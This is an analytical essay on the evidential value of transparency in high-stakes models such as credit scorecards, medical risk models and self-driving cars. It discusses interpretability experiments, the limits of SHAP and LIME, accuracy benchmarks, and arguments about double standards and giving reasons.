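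The team had trained another system on the same data, which was less accurate but produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia.

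An accuracy test could not expose the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients died after intensive care and that 20% would have died at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% is accurate for the test patients, and a larger test would only confirm that figure more precisely. But if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of it, they lose the treatment that kept their risk low. This problem is common in machine learning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so measured accuracy stays high.

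The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma input. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who might also have received aggressive care. So they chose logistic regression. Its weight on asthma was also negative, but they could set it to zero or make it positive.

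Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up 56 terms, consisting of a curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The readable model was at least as accurate as the less readable ones, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

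Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the old test patients, so anyone who judged models by test scores alone would prefer the dangerous, unrepaired version.

Someone could have found the same fault in a neural network by changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and watching the predicted risk fall. But they would have had to suspect asthma first, whereas people noticed the problem in the readable rule without looking for it. The readable system was also not the one the team most wanted to use. A developer who prefers an opaque model can deliberately do the same by training a readable model on the same data and showing it to experts. The experts will see only the patterns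 that the readable model can learn, which is why the team remained uneasy about the more accurate networks.

One case can't show how often reviewers catch such faults. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what every doctor knows.

### Typing errors in a long form

Transparency may also help people catch errors in the inputs. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, counts 137 items that staff enter by hand for each COMPAS score. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, about 75% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

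This risk comes from the number of inputs, so a published rule with 137 inputs would carry it too. With 12 inputs, as in the bank's scorecard, the chance of an error falls to 11%. Transparency matters more when someone tries to correct a wrong entry, and secrecy is then a bigger obstacle than complexity. A prisoner can spot a wrong entry from a copy of the form, but needs the score recalculated to show that the entry made a difference. A published formula makes that possible, as does a right to have the owner run the system again with the correct entry, which takes seconds even for an ensemble of 500 trees.

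### Experiments on people who use readable models

The doctors in the pneumonia project reviewed the rules before anyone used them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead studied people who see a model's predictions one case at a time and must decide whether to follow them. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment. In the main comparison, the model used either two of those facts or all eight, and participants either could or couldn't see its weights. The two-fact and eight-fact models almost always made identical predictions.

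The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and subtracted $260,000. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000. That was far too high, because the model didn't include the number of bedrooms. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have given a much lower estimate.

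The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-input model, even though relying on it more would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

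In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the strange layout. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again did worse than people who couldn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly. Where transparency did harm, the test statistics imply a small to moderate effect of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

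The participants were not loan officers or doctors, and they had no stake in the apartments. Still, the results count against the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes. They also suggest using software to flag unusual cases, which is easy to do whether or not anyone can read the model.

The experiments also contain some evidence for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that a black box would have made this harder. The same formula helped people who studied it in advance, as a validator would, but hindered people who used it case by case, as a loan officer would. Nobody in these experiments was a professional validator, so the experiments don't show how reliably one would find such a fault.

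### How SHAP and LIME explain a loan decision

A bank that can't interpret its ensemble model will probably rely on post hoc explanations. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30% when the average is 10%, and that the applicant differs from the average applicant only in having a missed payment and a high card balance.

SHAP first estimates what the ensemble would predict from only some of the facts about an applicant. It fills in the missing facts with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions.

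| What the ensemble knows about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
| The missed payment only | 14% |
| The high balance only | 16% |
| Both facts | 30% |

If SHAP adds the missed payment first, that payment raises the risk by 4 points and the balance then raises it by 16. In the other order, the balance adds 6 points and the missed payment adds 14. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 9 points to the missed payment and 11 to the balance, so the bank would tell the applicant that the card balance mattered most. Together the two inputs account for the whole 20-point difference from the average. Twelve inputs have 4,096 combinations, and several hundred have far too many to try, so the software uses shortcuts based on the structure of the trees or takes a sample.

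LIME makes a few thousand altered copies of the application and has the ensemble score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For this applicant they might be 12 points for the missed payment and 14 for the balance.

### Where these explanations go wrong

Neither method reproduces the ensemble's calculation. If LIME's formula matches the ensemble's 30% for this applicant, it implies a risk of 30 − 12 − 14 = 4% for someone with neither problem, but the ensemble's figure is 10%. SHAP's numbers always add up correctly, but they are easy to misread. Bringing the card balance down to a typical level would lower the applicant's risk by about 16 points, from 30% to 14%, not the 11 points SHAP assigns to the balance.

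Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Rudin adds that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, nobody can trust it or the black box. This goes too far, since a bank can measure how often the explanation and the model disagree and find out where. An explanation can also leave things out and still be accurate about what it covers.

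Rudin's stronger point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate how the model calculated them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Rudin therefore thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations.

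Explanations can also change when the model hasn't. In the example, SHAP compared the applicant with all other applicants. If the bank compares the applicant only with people who also have high balances, the starting point becomes 16%. The missed payment then accounts for all 14 remaining points and the balance for none, so the main reason for refusal changes. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so a second run may reverse the order of two inputs as close as 12 and 14 points.

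A dishonest developer can also exploit the altered copies. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a biased model that recognises the copies and treats them differently from real applications, so that both methods produce an innocent explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A bank has more reason to worry about this manipulation with a vendor's model than with its own.

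Post hoc methods can still help. A validator who sees that a postcode accounts for a large part of many scores has found something worth checking. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that, although post hoc methods can succeed on language models, ordinary training does nothing to guarantee that they will. The same is true of the ensemble.

### Whether explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects

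The asthma rule was valuable because it revealed a problem that nobody had thought to check for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can do the same for opaque models, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a false clue, such as a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images for one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the clue to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

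The researchers then tried three types of explanation. Some highlight the parts of an image that affect the result, some measure how much the model relies on a concept that the user names, and some list the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the highlighting methods pointed to it fairly well. When they looked only at ordinary images, as someone unaware of the tag might do, the explanations gave no clear sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

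The highlighting methods also raised false alarms, often marking the tag even when the model did not use it. A validator who trusted them might reject a sound model or waste time repairing it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about false clues, the median rating of a flawed model was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those given the concept-based method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

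These results bear only indirectly on lending, since the study used images and did not report on SHAP or LIME. A bank's inputs also have names, so a validator who sees "branch code" high on a list may become suspicious more easily than someone looking at a patch of pixels. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar study of text classifiers, in which success depended on the task, the false clue and the dataset.

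Other researchers have been more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown false clues. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link each prediction to specific regions of training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts that conventional methods miss. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), the researchers added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. Their explanation method at first highlighted ordinary features of the photographs, but it pointed to the circle after up to five rounds of adjustment to the flawed model.

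In that last experiment, the researchers knew about the circle and examined pictures that contained it. Their result shows that a method can confirm a suspicion, which Adebayo and colleagues had already found for visible clues. A better test would give validators a mixture of sound and flawed models without saying which were which, and count how many they sorted correctly.

### How much accuracy a transparent model costs

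A bank could avoid most of these problems by choosing a readable model if such models were always as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. In a credit-scoring contest with about 10,000 applicants and 23 inputs, Rudin's team built a readable model that reached 73.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.806. The best opaque models reached 73% and 0.80.

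Other comparisons on tabular data support this view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, which has a readable curve for each input, had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. It scored 0.919, compared with 0.917 for two kinds of boosted trees. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues of seven such additive models with five black boxes on 20 datasets, which also challenged the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

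But the result depends heavily on which readable and opaque models a study compares. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of boosted trees on three of them and fell more than 0.4 behind on three others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the type of task that includes predicting default, so a bank would have to try several methods.

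The opaque models have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about 10 datasets out of 11. The table gives results from *TabAbax* (November 2026). The percentages show how much lower, on average, the best model's error on each dataset was than the listed model's, a measure defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

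| Model | Elo, classification | Best model's error lower by | Elo, regression | Best model's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (opaque) | 1,929 | 4% | 2,269 | 1% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees (opaque) | 1,365 | 20% | 1,444 | 11% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 1,302 | 22% | 1,150 | 16% |
| Logistic or linear regression (readable) | 1,070 | 32% | 435 | 39% |

In classification, the explainable boosting machine is nearly as good as XGBoost, which should beat it on only 59% of datasets. This is roughly what Rudin would predict. In regression, where the task is to predict a quantity, XGBoost should beat it on 84% of datasets. LimiX-2 is well ahead of both and should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 97% of classification datasets.

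The difference in error is large enough to matter to a lender. If a readable credit model has an AUC of 0.84, it falls 0.16 short of a perfect score, and reducing that shortfall by 22% would raise the AUC to about 0.875. This gain overstates what the lender could expect from any one opaque model, because the benchmark uses the best of 99 entries separately for each dataset.

*Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains how tabular foundation models such as LimiX-2 work. Developers train a large network once, typically on millions of artificial tables. The network can then use a new table of past cases to predict the outcomes of other cases without further training. A bank could give it a table of old loans and get predictions for new applicants, but the bank would have only the network and the table to inspect, with no separate credit formula.

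The benchmark is limited evidence about lending for two reasons. Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time, so a high rating is weak evidence of how a model will do in a recession. The benchmark also keeps each dataset fixed, and Rudin argues that this misses the main benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, and Rudin's team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and correcting them. A supporter of opaque models might reply that the team could then have trained an opaque model on the corrected data.

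For images, Rudin argues that interpretable networks can be as accurate as black boxes. Rudin's group built one for mammograms that compares parts of a lesion with stored examples and describes the lesion's edges before it estimates whether the lesion is malignant. A radiologist can check those steps but can't follow how the network calculates that two patches look alike, so the system is easier to check than an ordinary network but not fully transparent. For free text, no scorecard or small decision tree comes close to matching a large language model.

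Rudin's claim that interpretable models can perform as well as opaque ones largely holds for many data tables with a modest number of meaningful inputs, if the bank uses a flexible interpretable model and compares it with boosted trees. The claim is weaker against the newest opaque models, so Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes that have equally good interpretable rivals would exclude fewer of them.

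### How much credit a validator should give

Transparency helps most when a validator knows the subject and has time to study the model before anyone uses it. They can then catch a relationship in the wrong direction, an input the model shouldn't use, or a pattern created by past treatment. A doctor or loan officer who sees the model's weights beside each case gains much less, and may even overlook something odd about the case. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions that likewise found interpretable models, as a class, no easier to explain.

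The bank should therefore give credit only for what a qualified reviewer has checked, so a formula that nobody has studied should get no credit. In the earlier calculation about clean tests, reading the formula replaced thousands of tests only when it made the validator nearly certain that a particular fault was absent. A validator can get that certainty from a positive weight on missed payments in a scorecard, but not from a SHAP chart, which summarises the ensemble's behaviour only on selected applications.

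False alarms further reduce the value of a post hoc explanation. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault, and an explanation method flags 60% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones. The probability of a fault then rises from 50% to 60% if a model is flagged and falls to 40% if it isn't. Neither result would justify approving or rejecting a model.

A validator can still use an alarm to decide where to look. If SHAP suggests that the ensemble penalises people for changing their phone number, the bank can change that entry on several thousand real applications, score them again and see whether the scores change. The bank should count the result of that test as evidence about the model, and the result would be equally good evidence if a loan officer's hunch had prompted the test.

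## Unfamiliarity and the charge of a double standard

A validator who has tested the ensemble thoroughly may still hesitate to approve a rule that nobody has read. Critics suspect that the demand for stricter validation comes more from this hesitation than from any measurable risk. They often attribute the hesitation to unfamiliarity, which can mean either that a system feels strange to the people who judge it or that it lacks a record of use and failure.

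### A feeling and a record

A feeling of strangeness can disappear without any new evidence. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, mention anecdotes about people who are nervous when they first get into a self-driving car, soon relax and may come to trust it too much. One ride can remove that nervousness, but a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers. People can also feel at ease with a system that deserves suspicion. Epic's sepsis model used a statistical method that hospitals had known for decades, but it performed far worse in Michigan than Epic had reported.

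Unfamiliarity could matter indirectly. An experienced validator may sense that something is wrong before being able to say what. That is a good reason to run a particular test, but the bank should then go by the result. Staff may also misuse an unfamiliar system. A new scorecard carries that risk too, and the bank can measure it by watching how staff use the model.

The lack of a track record is a better reason to ask for more evidence, because it leaves the bank unsure how often a system fails and in what conditions. Time and testing can provide that information, and everyone can see when they have.

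### Four credit models

Suppose the bank can choose among four models, all with an AUC of 0.84 on the same recent loans. Two are scorecards and two are ensembles. One of each is new, and the bank has used the other, unchanged, since 2006. The bank wants to know whether missing a payment ever improves an applicant's score, and whether the model still ranks borrowers well in a recession.

| Model | Can a missed payment improve the score? | Does it work in a recession? |
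|---|---|---|
| New scorecard | No, because the weight has the right sign | Unknown |
| New ensemble | In under 1 in 1,000 cases, after 2,995 clean tests | Unknown |
| Scorecard used since 2006 | No, because the weight has the right sign | The bank has seen how it did |
| Ensemble used since 2006 | In under 1 in 1,000 cases, after 2,995 clean tests | The bank has seen how it did |

The lack of a record counts equally against both new models. A reviewer can read all 12 weights of the new scorecard and still not know whether they will still be accurate when many borrowers lose their jobs at once. Twenty years of use does not help answer the question about missed payments, because lenders don't ordinarily score the same applicant a second time with one more missed payment.

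If the bank is mainly worried about a recession, it should therefore ask for more evidence about the new scorecard than about the old ensemble. Under a rule that puts the whole extra burden on opaque models, it would ask for more evidence about the ensemble instead. Old opaque systems do exist; card companies, for example, have used neural networks to detect fraud since the early 1990s.

A long record can also contain less evidence than it seems to. The bank's record covers the recessions of 2007–09 and 2020, but in 2020 many US borrowers fell behind less often than before, because the government sent them money and lenders let them postpone payments. So only the 2007–09 recession tested the models in the way the bank has in mind.

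Opacity makes a difference when the bank changes a model. If it refits the old scorecard and the weight on missed payments moves from 0.70 to 0.72, a reviewer can see that the new version is nearly the same and that most of the record still applies. If it retrains the ensemble, the new version may behave differently in a recession even if its AUC is the same. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in other systems. The bank can compare the two versions' scores on old applications, but it has less reason to rely on the old record in conditions those applications do not cover. A record is therefore worth about the same for both kinds of model until the bank updates them, after which more of it still applies to the transparent one.

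### Dread and unknown risks

Psychologists have studied which risks people want governments to control. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on characteristics such as newness and how much control people have over the risk. Slovic reported in *Science* in 1987 that, in this and later work, most of the characteristics fell into two groups. "Dread risk" combined lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown risk" combined newness, unobservable effects, delayed harm and gaps in scientific knowledge. Nuclear power scored high on both.

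The "unknown" group mixes the two kinds of unfamiliarity, because it includes both gaps in scientific knowledge, which are missing records, and newness, which may be only a feeling. But people's desire for strict regulation followed dread much more closely than unfamiliarity. By that measure, a credit model should worry people less than a reactor, however little they know about either.

Slovic also noticed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a train crash that kills many, because they take the small accident as a sign of worse to come. This is partly sensible. Suppose an older system has failed 100 times in a million uses and a newer one once in 10,000, so both have a measured rate of 100 failures per million. One more failure would raise the estimate to 101 for the older system and 200 for the newer one.

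### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Self-driving cars are new and opaque, and several surveys have measured how much safer than human drivers people want them to be. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans about the minimum safety they would accept in a ride-sharing car. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Most respondents also thought very highly of their own driving, with a median estimate that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

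In a later experiment, researchers asked 1,925 people what share of US drivers a self-driving car or a human driver would have to beat on safety. The average answer was 79% for a self-driving car and 68% for a human driver. Most of the demand for exceptional safety therefore applied to human drivers too, and the double standard was the remaining 11 points. The researchers told half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants rated their own driving lower and asked less of human drivers, but they did not ask significantly less of self-driving cars.

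Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, described traffic risks of various sizes to 499 people in China, some from human driving and some from self-driving cars, and asked whether each was acceptable. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of the Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. Across different levels of acceptance, people in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe. Human driving also failed the Koreans' standard, since South Korea's actual death rate was more than eight times the rate that half of them said they would accept from human drivers.

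People in these surveys may have reacted to the technology itself, since they were told the risk and anyone who believed the figures had no need of a longer record. They may also have doubted the figures. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the car, and lower trust accounted for the difference. A student who distrusts the car may dislike machines, or may doubt that anyone can know the failure rate of something so new. The surveys cannot separate these reasons. They also cannot separate newness from opacity, which Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) list as a separate obstacle in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*.

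British evidence gives some support to the idea that people want a track record. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% of respondents would use a car that just met this standard, and 57% would use one that was slightly safer. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops on how companies should prove that their cars qualify. Participants most trusted independent certification and data from real roads, and they distrusted information from manufacturers.

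Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks self-driving cars should be perhaps ten times as safe as the average driver. His reason is that the evidence for their safety is still weak, which does not depend on how the public feels about them. A wide margin makes safety easier to prove. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet only 10% safer would have a 7% chance, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer than human drivers.

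A margin of this kind should shrink as the cars log more miles. If it rests only on strangeness, better performance cannot reduce it, and insisting on it could lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation projection that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The projection assumes that people would use the cars, so a regulator has to take public fear seriously. It can respond with independent tests and published crash data without treating the fear as evidence of danger.

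### Genetically modified crops

Governments faced a similar choice over genetically modified crops. They could regulate by process, applying special rules to any plant made with certain techniques. Or they could regulate by product, assessing a plant's traits, such as whether it produces a toxin or might spread as a weed, regardless of how it was made.

The United States officially chose in 1986 to regulate biotechnology by its products rather than the process used to make them. For many years, though, the Department of Agriculture's reviews depended on whether a developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, which is partly a question about process. Canada applies the principle more consistently by reviewing plants with novel traits, including those from conventional breeding. A new herbicide-tolerant crop can need a review there even if its breeders never transferred a gene.

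The European Union chose to regulate organisms by how they were modified. Its 2001 directive covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally, but it exempts older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, because they have a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer methods such as gene editing did not qualify for the exemption. Radiation changes many genes at random, and breeders may never learn which ones, whereas gene editing usually makes a few changes at chosen places. The EU was thus more lenient towards radiation, whose results people understood less, because people had used it for longer. In December 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed to treat some gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

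In its 1993 guidance on growing new crops on a larger scale, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined "familiarity" as the knowledge and experience available for a safety assessment, including experience with the crop, the new trait, the local environment and how they interact. Familiarity in this sense is not the same as safety. For example, farmers keep out some invasive weeds because they know a great deal about them.

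The OECD's approach lets assessors reuse knowledge. If they know maize well and a certain trait from other crops, they can concentrate on how the two interact. A bank can do the same with its new scorecard. Lenders have used scorecards for more than 60 years, so the bank knows they tend to go wrong when the mix of applicants changes. It knows less about boosted trees, but that gap is closing as lenders use them, and the extra evidence the bank asks for should shrink at the same rate.

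The precedent of genetically engineered crops counts against rules that single out "machine learning", because machine learning is a process and can produce models as readable as CORELS rule lists. Considering opacity is compatible with the precedent, since opacity is a property of the finished model. In 2016, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated sign that foods from genetically engineered crops were less safe than other foods. That finding supports lighter checks on similar crops now, but it doesn't show that regulators were wrong to ask for more evidence in the 1990s, before that safety record existed.

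### Whether people meet the standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to a standard that people do not meet. Loan officers and judges give reasons for their decisions, but nobody asks them to explain what happened in their brains. A loan officer's reasons for refusing an applicant may leave out what decided the matter, such as the applicant's clothes. Research also suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors.

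Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, saying so explains her behaviour better than listing her firing neurons would. They want algorithms to give explanations at a similar level, such as telling a driver who missed the cheapest insurance rate that driving less at night would have changed the result. They object to a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which said that a system with a substantial effect on someone's life should not go into use unless it can fully explain its decisions.

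They are right that people are hard to inspect, but people are also hard to test. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent US employers nearly 5,000 invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than similar ones with Black-sounding names. The experiment took months and required more than a thousand job advertisements. A bank can change one entry on 5,000 applications and have the ensemble score them again in seconds. It would be reasonable to test the ensemble more than a loan officer because it is so easy to test, although the scorecard is easy to test too.

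But the comparison with people answers only part of the question. A loan officer's opacity is relevant if the bank would otherwise use a loan officer instead of the ensemble, but not if it would use an equally accurate scorecard. Society's tolerance of opacity in people also does not show that opacity is harmless.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the flight software to push the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high explains little. Investigators needed to know that its designers had let it rely on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that because people can examine and change the design of an algorithm much more easily than that of a brain, they bear more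 responsibility for the algorithm and should by default make it more transparent.

The example supports reviewing the design of any important system, but it provides little evidence about opaque ones in particular. The 737 MAX software was conventional code that engineers could read. An engineer who understood none of a neural network's weights could still discover that it relied on one sensor, and could test it by feeding it a false reading.

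Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs or reasons. An image classifier might depend on a combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise. An approximate explanation might misrepresent the classifier, so they conclude that people must fall back on explaining its design. But a complete list of the classifier's weights would not help a patient or a validator much. If neither a reason nor a useful account of the design is available, people can only gather evidence of how the system performs or choose not to use it.

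The argument from human opacity is common in medicine. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, lists it among the reasons against requiring explainable AI. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, agree that doctors often use rules of thumb and cannot fully explain every diagnosis. But a doctor chooses a rule of thumb, can drop it when it seems unreliable, and can therefore take responsibility for the result. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from AI may have no such choice. Kempt and colleagues think this justifies a higher standard for AI, which hospitals and regulators should apply mostly when they certify a system, as they do with medicines.

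This is a good argument for careful certification, but it depends on whether the doctor can opt out, so it would apply equally to a simple points score that a hospital made compulsory. Kempt and colleagues go too far when they also say that nobody should certify an AI that is no better than human doctors. The Swedish screening trial was designed to show that radiologists with AI were no worse than those without it, and a hospital short of radiologists had much to gain from 44% fewer readings even if detection had stayed the same.

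### One model and a hundred loan officers

A widely used model can do more damage than a single loan officer. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, and that standards should rise with the stakes whether a person or a model decides. That seems right, but their reply leaves out how errors combine.

Suppose 100 loan officers each decide on 1,000 applications a year, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden prejudice that leads to 50 wrong refusals. The bank should expect 50 wrong refusals a year in total. Now suppose one model decides on all 100,000 applications and has a 1% chance of an equivalent fault. The expected number is still 50, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 5,000. With the officers, if their prejudices are independent, the chance of even 550 wrong refusals is below one in 100 million. An applicant whom one officer treats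 unfairly can also try another, but if every lender uses the same model, the applicant gets the same answer everywhere.

Real officers share prejudices and training, so their errors are less independent than this. Still, correlated error is a good reason to examine a shared model more closely than any one officer, and that reason applies just as much to a readable scorecard that every lender uses. A single investigation of the shared model also covers all 100,000 decisions.

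People also work under institutions built for them, including licences, appeals and the threat of dismissal. Zerilli and colleagues answer that appeals are often narrow, and that machines need no threats because they have no bad motives. But the companies that build and sell the machines do have motives, which is a reason for independent checks.

A British learner can qualify after a practical driving test of about 40 minutes, which would be far too little for a new self-driving system. This double standard is justified, though it can look like prejudice against machines, because the examiner already knows a great deal about people in general. Someone who can handle a roundabout will almost certainly recognise a child in a costume, and the usual ways in which people fail, such as drinking or falling asleep, are well known. There is no such record for a new driving system, so the examiner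 would have to test many abilities that nobody thinks of testing in people. The extra testing would still be justified if engineers could read every line of the system's code.

### Giving people reasons

People affected by a system's decisions may want reasons even when it works perfectly. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines GOV-1, a program that chooses candidates for all government jobs. It is fair, people trust it, nothing selects better candidates, and anyone it rejects can have another system review the application. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes for a government job cannot tell whether to study for higher grades or spend a year abroad.

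Vaassen argues that GOV-1 undermines the student's autonomy, meaning the ability to shape one's life according to one's own plans. No accuracy test could answer this complaint, because GOV-1 is already as accurate as possible in the example. The complaint involves no double standard, because a human committee that kept its criteria secret would do the same harm.

It would help the student to know which changes reliably affect the result. Several options would be better than one, since a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. The student does not need the whole rule, and could do little with a list of the nodes that a network activated. An opaque system can sometimes identify useful changes, while a transparent system provides no information to the student if its owner keeps it secret.

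There are other grounds for giving reasons. Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure lets people challenge the basis of a wrong decision. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) describes and then disputes a political argument that decisions about people's vital interests are legitimate only if they come with reasons. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found a general view that people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision through the same processes as a human one.

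US lending law already contains a duty of this kind. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a model too complex to explain does not excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. The changes it proposed to Regulation B that November concerned other matters, such as liability for policies with unequal effects on different groups.

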